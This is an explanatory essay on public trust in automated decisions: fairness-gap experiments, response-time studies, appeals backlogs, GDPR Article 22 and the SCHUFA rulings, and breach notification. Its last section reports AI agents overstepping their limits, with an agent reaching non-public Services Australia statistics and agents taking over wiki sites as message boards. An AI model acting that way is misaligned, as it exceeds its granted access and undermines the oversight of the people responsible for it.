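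Most people seem to consider a machine's decision less fair than a human's. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found this "human-AI fairness gap" in two experiments comparing human and AI judges. A hearing before the AI judge narrowed the gap, as did decisions that were easier to interpret. The human judge's advantage seemed to come more from participants' belief that humans are accurate and thorough than from a feeling that humans listen better. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, also conclude that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

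Adding a human judge can completely close the gap in perceived fairness. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) showed 7,651 participants decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. The combination seemed as fair to participants as a human judge alone, even when the person barely reviewed the recommendation. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, summarises an earlier version of the research in which participants learned whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and a brief review was enough to close the gap.

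The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The bakery's bank could apparently gain as much acceptance from a reviewer who approves memos in 20 seconds as from one who reads them. The bank therefore can't rely on public opinion to reveal the difference, and needs the planted errors to find out whether its reviewers are checking the memos.

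People do sometimes care how much humans are involved in a decision. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach gave participants short descriptions of policing, school admissions and refugee placement, with four levels of human involvement. Participants rated algorithmic predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest and fully automated decisions as the least fair. But they knew how much the officials had done, which someone refused by a bank usually does not.

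Whether people want a human to decide also depends on the kind of decision. Watamura asked 1,384 people in Japan about 46 legal disputes, and they strongly preferred a human adjudicator when the dispute was about a personal relationship. Disputes about institutions and procedures formed a separate group. A standard business loan is probably closer to that group than to a custody case, though the owners of a family firm may see a bank's refusal to extend their overdraft as personal.

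Managers may also overestimate how much their safeguards reassure the public. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments on the use of algorithms in child protection with 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens. Making the algorithm transparent and leaving discretion to a person both increased perceived legitimacy, but more among administrators than among citizens.

### When speed lowers or raises trust

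People read meaning into how long a decision takes. In seven studies with 1,928 participants, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, tested whether they read it differently for people and machines. In one study, 486 participants imagined that they worked in sales and received forecasts from a colleague or an algorithm. The researchers described some forecasts as immediate and others as coming "after a long pause". Participants then rated their accuracy from 1 to 7:

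| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants judged a slow colleague much more accurate than a fast one, but a slow algorithm slightly less accurate than a fast one. They thought the slower colleague and the slower algorithm had both made more effort. But 81% considered forecasting difficult for a person and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm, so extra effort by the algorithm did not count in its favour.

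Participants rated a slow algorithm lower than a fast one, and the gap grew with experience, from 0.44 points to 0.78 over 12 football predictions. When they could earn a small bonus by choosing predictions that came true, they chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although speed was unrelated to prediction quality.

The pattern depends on how hard the task seems. In two smaller studies, researchers told participants that some predictions were very difficult because little information was available. Participants then judged slow predictions to be more accurate overall, whether they came from a person or an algorithm. A baker who has sent a lender a box of untidy accounts may therefore find an instant refusal careless, even if an instant answer about a standard car loan would seem efficient.

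Later experiments with chatbots complicate the result further. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the same model to begin answering. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11). The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they rated the answers.

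How people judge an AI's answer may depend more on what they see while waiting than on how long they wait. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. For some repeated questions, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one all at once. Identical text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually but only 29% when it appeared all at once, and visitors more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage. Doubling the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question.

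These experiments involved delays of seconds on a screen or imaginary forecasts, and no participant lost a home or a benefit. They are good evidence that people judge an answer partly by how it arrives, but we can infer little from them about how people would react to being refused a loan in a minute instead of a fortnight. A bank could also exploit the finding by holding back a finished refusal for two days so that it looks considered. Tan and her colleagues recognise that manipulating response times can come close to deception. A delay is defensible if it gives the customer time to object or a reviewer time to read the file.

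Speed can raise trust when people are waiting for money. Someone who receives the right insurance payment the next morning can check the amount and doesn't need a hearing. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) measured how much accuracy people would give up for faster welfare decisions. Across three studies, 3,249 people in the United States and Britain compared options such as an AI that decided a week sooner but wrongly rejected 5% more claims than public servants. On average, Americans accepted losing 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, and British participants accepted losing 5 points.

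But benefit claimants were less willing to let AI decide. On a scale from 0 to 100, their support was about 6 points lower than other people's in both countries. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, even when researchers paid participants in Britain for accurate guesses. An agency that surveys only the general public could therefore choose a faster system than its clients want.

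In the British study, wrongful rejections were also more strongly correlated with lost trust in the government (about 0.4) than speed was with gained trust (about 0.2). The comparison depends partly on the options the researchers offered, which ranged up to payments three weeks faster and 20% more wrongful rejections. Still, institutions would be unwise to count on prompt payments to make up for many wrongful rejections.

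One sensible response is to approve quickly and refuse more slowly. The bank's six reviewers could check nearly all of the agent's refusals if they did nothing else. But quick approvals can also do harm. A customer may be unable to repay the loan, and someone who is paid a benefit by mistake this month may have to repay it next year.

### Appeals must grow with decisions

When an institution moves a safeguard from before a decision to after it, the people who handle appeals get more work. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month and people appeal 3% of them. The appeals staff receive 300 cases a month and can handle 400. The office then introduces an AI agent and makes 60,000 decisions a month. If the appeal rate stays the same, the staff receive 1,800 appeals and fall behind by 1,400 each month.

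After six months, 8,400 people are waiting, and someone who appeals that day will wait about 21 months. If 40% of appeals normally succeed, about 3,360 of those people are waiting for the office to correct a mistake. The office still has an appeals procedure, but most of its clients can no longer get an answer in time to help them.

The number of decisions that the appeals staff can support is

*appeals they can handle* ÷ *share of decisions appealed*.

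Here it is 400 ÷ 0.03, or about 13,300 a month. To make 60,000 decisions a month, the office would need four and a half times its current appeals capacity. It should add that capacity before it switches on the agent, or limit the agent to the number of decisions the staff can support.

Correcting shared faults together would help, but even if 600 of the 1,800 appeals came from one misread rule, the other 1,200 would still be three times what the staff can handle. The appeal rate may also rise as chatbots make appeals easier to write. If it reached 5%, the office would receive 3,000 appeals a month.

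A longer form or a shorter deadline would also reduce the number of appeals, but would leave the wrong decisions in place. It is safer to keep paying a disputed benefit until someone has heard the appeal, at least when the claimant has little else to live on. The office then bears some of the cost of its backlog and has a reason to reduce it.

Appeals may do little for an institution's popularity. In Dong and her co-authors' British study, some participants learned that claimants could seek redress if they thought a rejection was unfair. The participants believed this, but it made no significant difference to whether they wanted AI to decide. An institution still needs an appeals office to be legitimate, even if the office does little for trust, because without one a person whom the agent has wrongly refused has no way to get the mistake corrected.

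### The right to contest an automated decision

European law gives individuals some of these safeguards. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples.

Despite this right, an institution may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. The GDPR therefore allows the person to be heard and a human to review the decision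 after it has been made.

The institution normally has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request under Article 22, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. An office with a 21-month backlog could not meet that deadline.

The word "solely" could leave a loophole, since a lender could have an employee sign every refusal. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, which scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender made the actual decision.

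The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA did not decide on the loan and the lender could not explain the score. If a bank's staff almost always approve what a supplier's model recommends, a court could likewise find that the recommendation was itself an automated decision.

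The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A high approval rate should not be conclusive, because it may only mean the system is accurate. Records of what reviewers read and which planted errors they caught would be better evidence that a person really decided.

In February 2025 the Court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach an automated decision about them. A complicated formula is not enough. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) similarly bases rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. On this view, "we counted only your winter income" is a better reason for refusing a loan than "insufficient score", because the baker can answer it with the summer accounts.

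Like the AI Act's entry on credit, the GDPR would probably help the baker only if the baker is a sole trader. Britain has since loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more decisions without human involvement. The Act sets tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, and keeps people's rights to information, to human intervention and to challenge a decision.

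### Telling people promptly when something goes wrong

People can contest an error only if they know about it, and sometimes only the institution that caused it can tell them. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing reached non-public statistics held by Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records.

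The government therefore found out 84 days after the event, and at least ten days after OpenAI did. In the meantime, OpenAI said on 5 September that incidents of this kind needed more transparency, after its agents took over wiki sites to use as message boards (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)).

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical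 matter and looked for technical contacts instead of going to ministers.

Kwon said the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. The company told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

Nobody has measured how much the delay reduced trust. In an August survey cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but this was before the public knew about the breach. The prime minister criticised both the breach and the delay, and OpenAI could have avoided the criticism of the delay by sending a short message in August.

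Early notice has risks of its own. The first facts may be wrong, and a bank that announces a cyberattack clumsily could frighten its depositors into withdrawing their money. The GDPR deals with this by letting institutions report in stages. They must normally tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, and can add details later.

The bakery's bank could do the same when it discovers in May that its agent has wrongly refused 120 seaside businesses. It could write to all of them that day, explain that it is rechecking their applications, and give a date for the new decision. If it waits until it has rechecked every application, the letter will be more complete, but some owners will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or missed the summer season.
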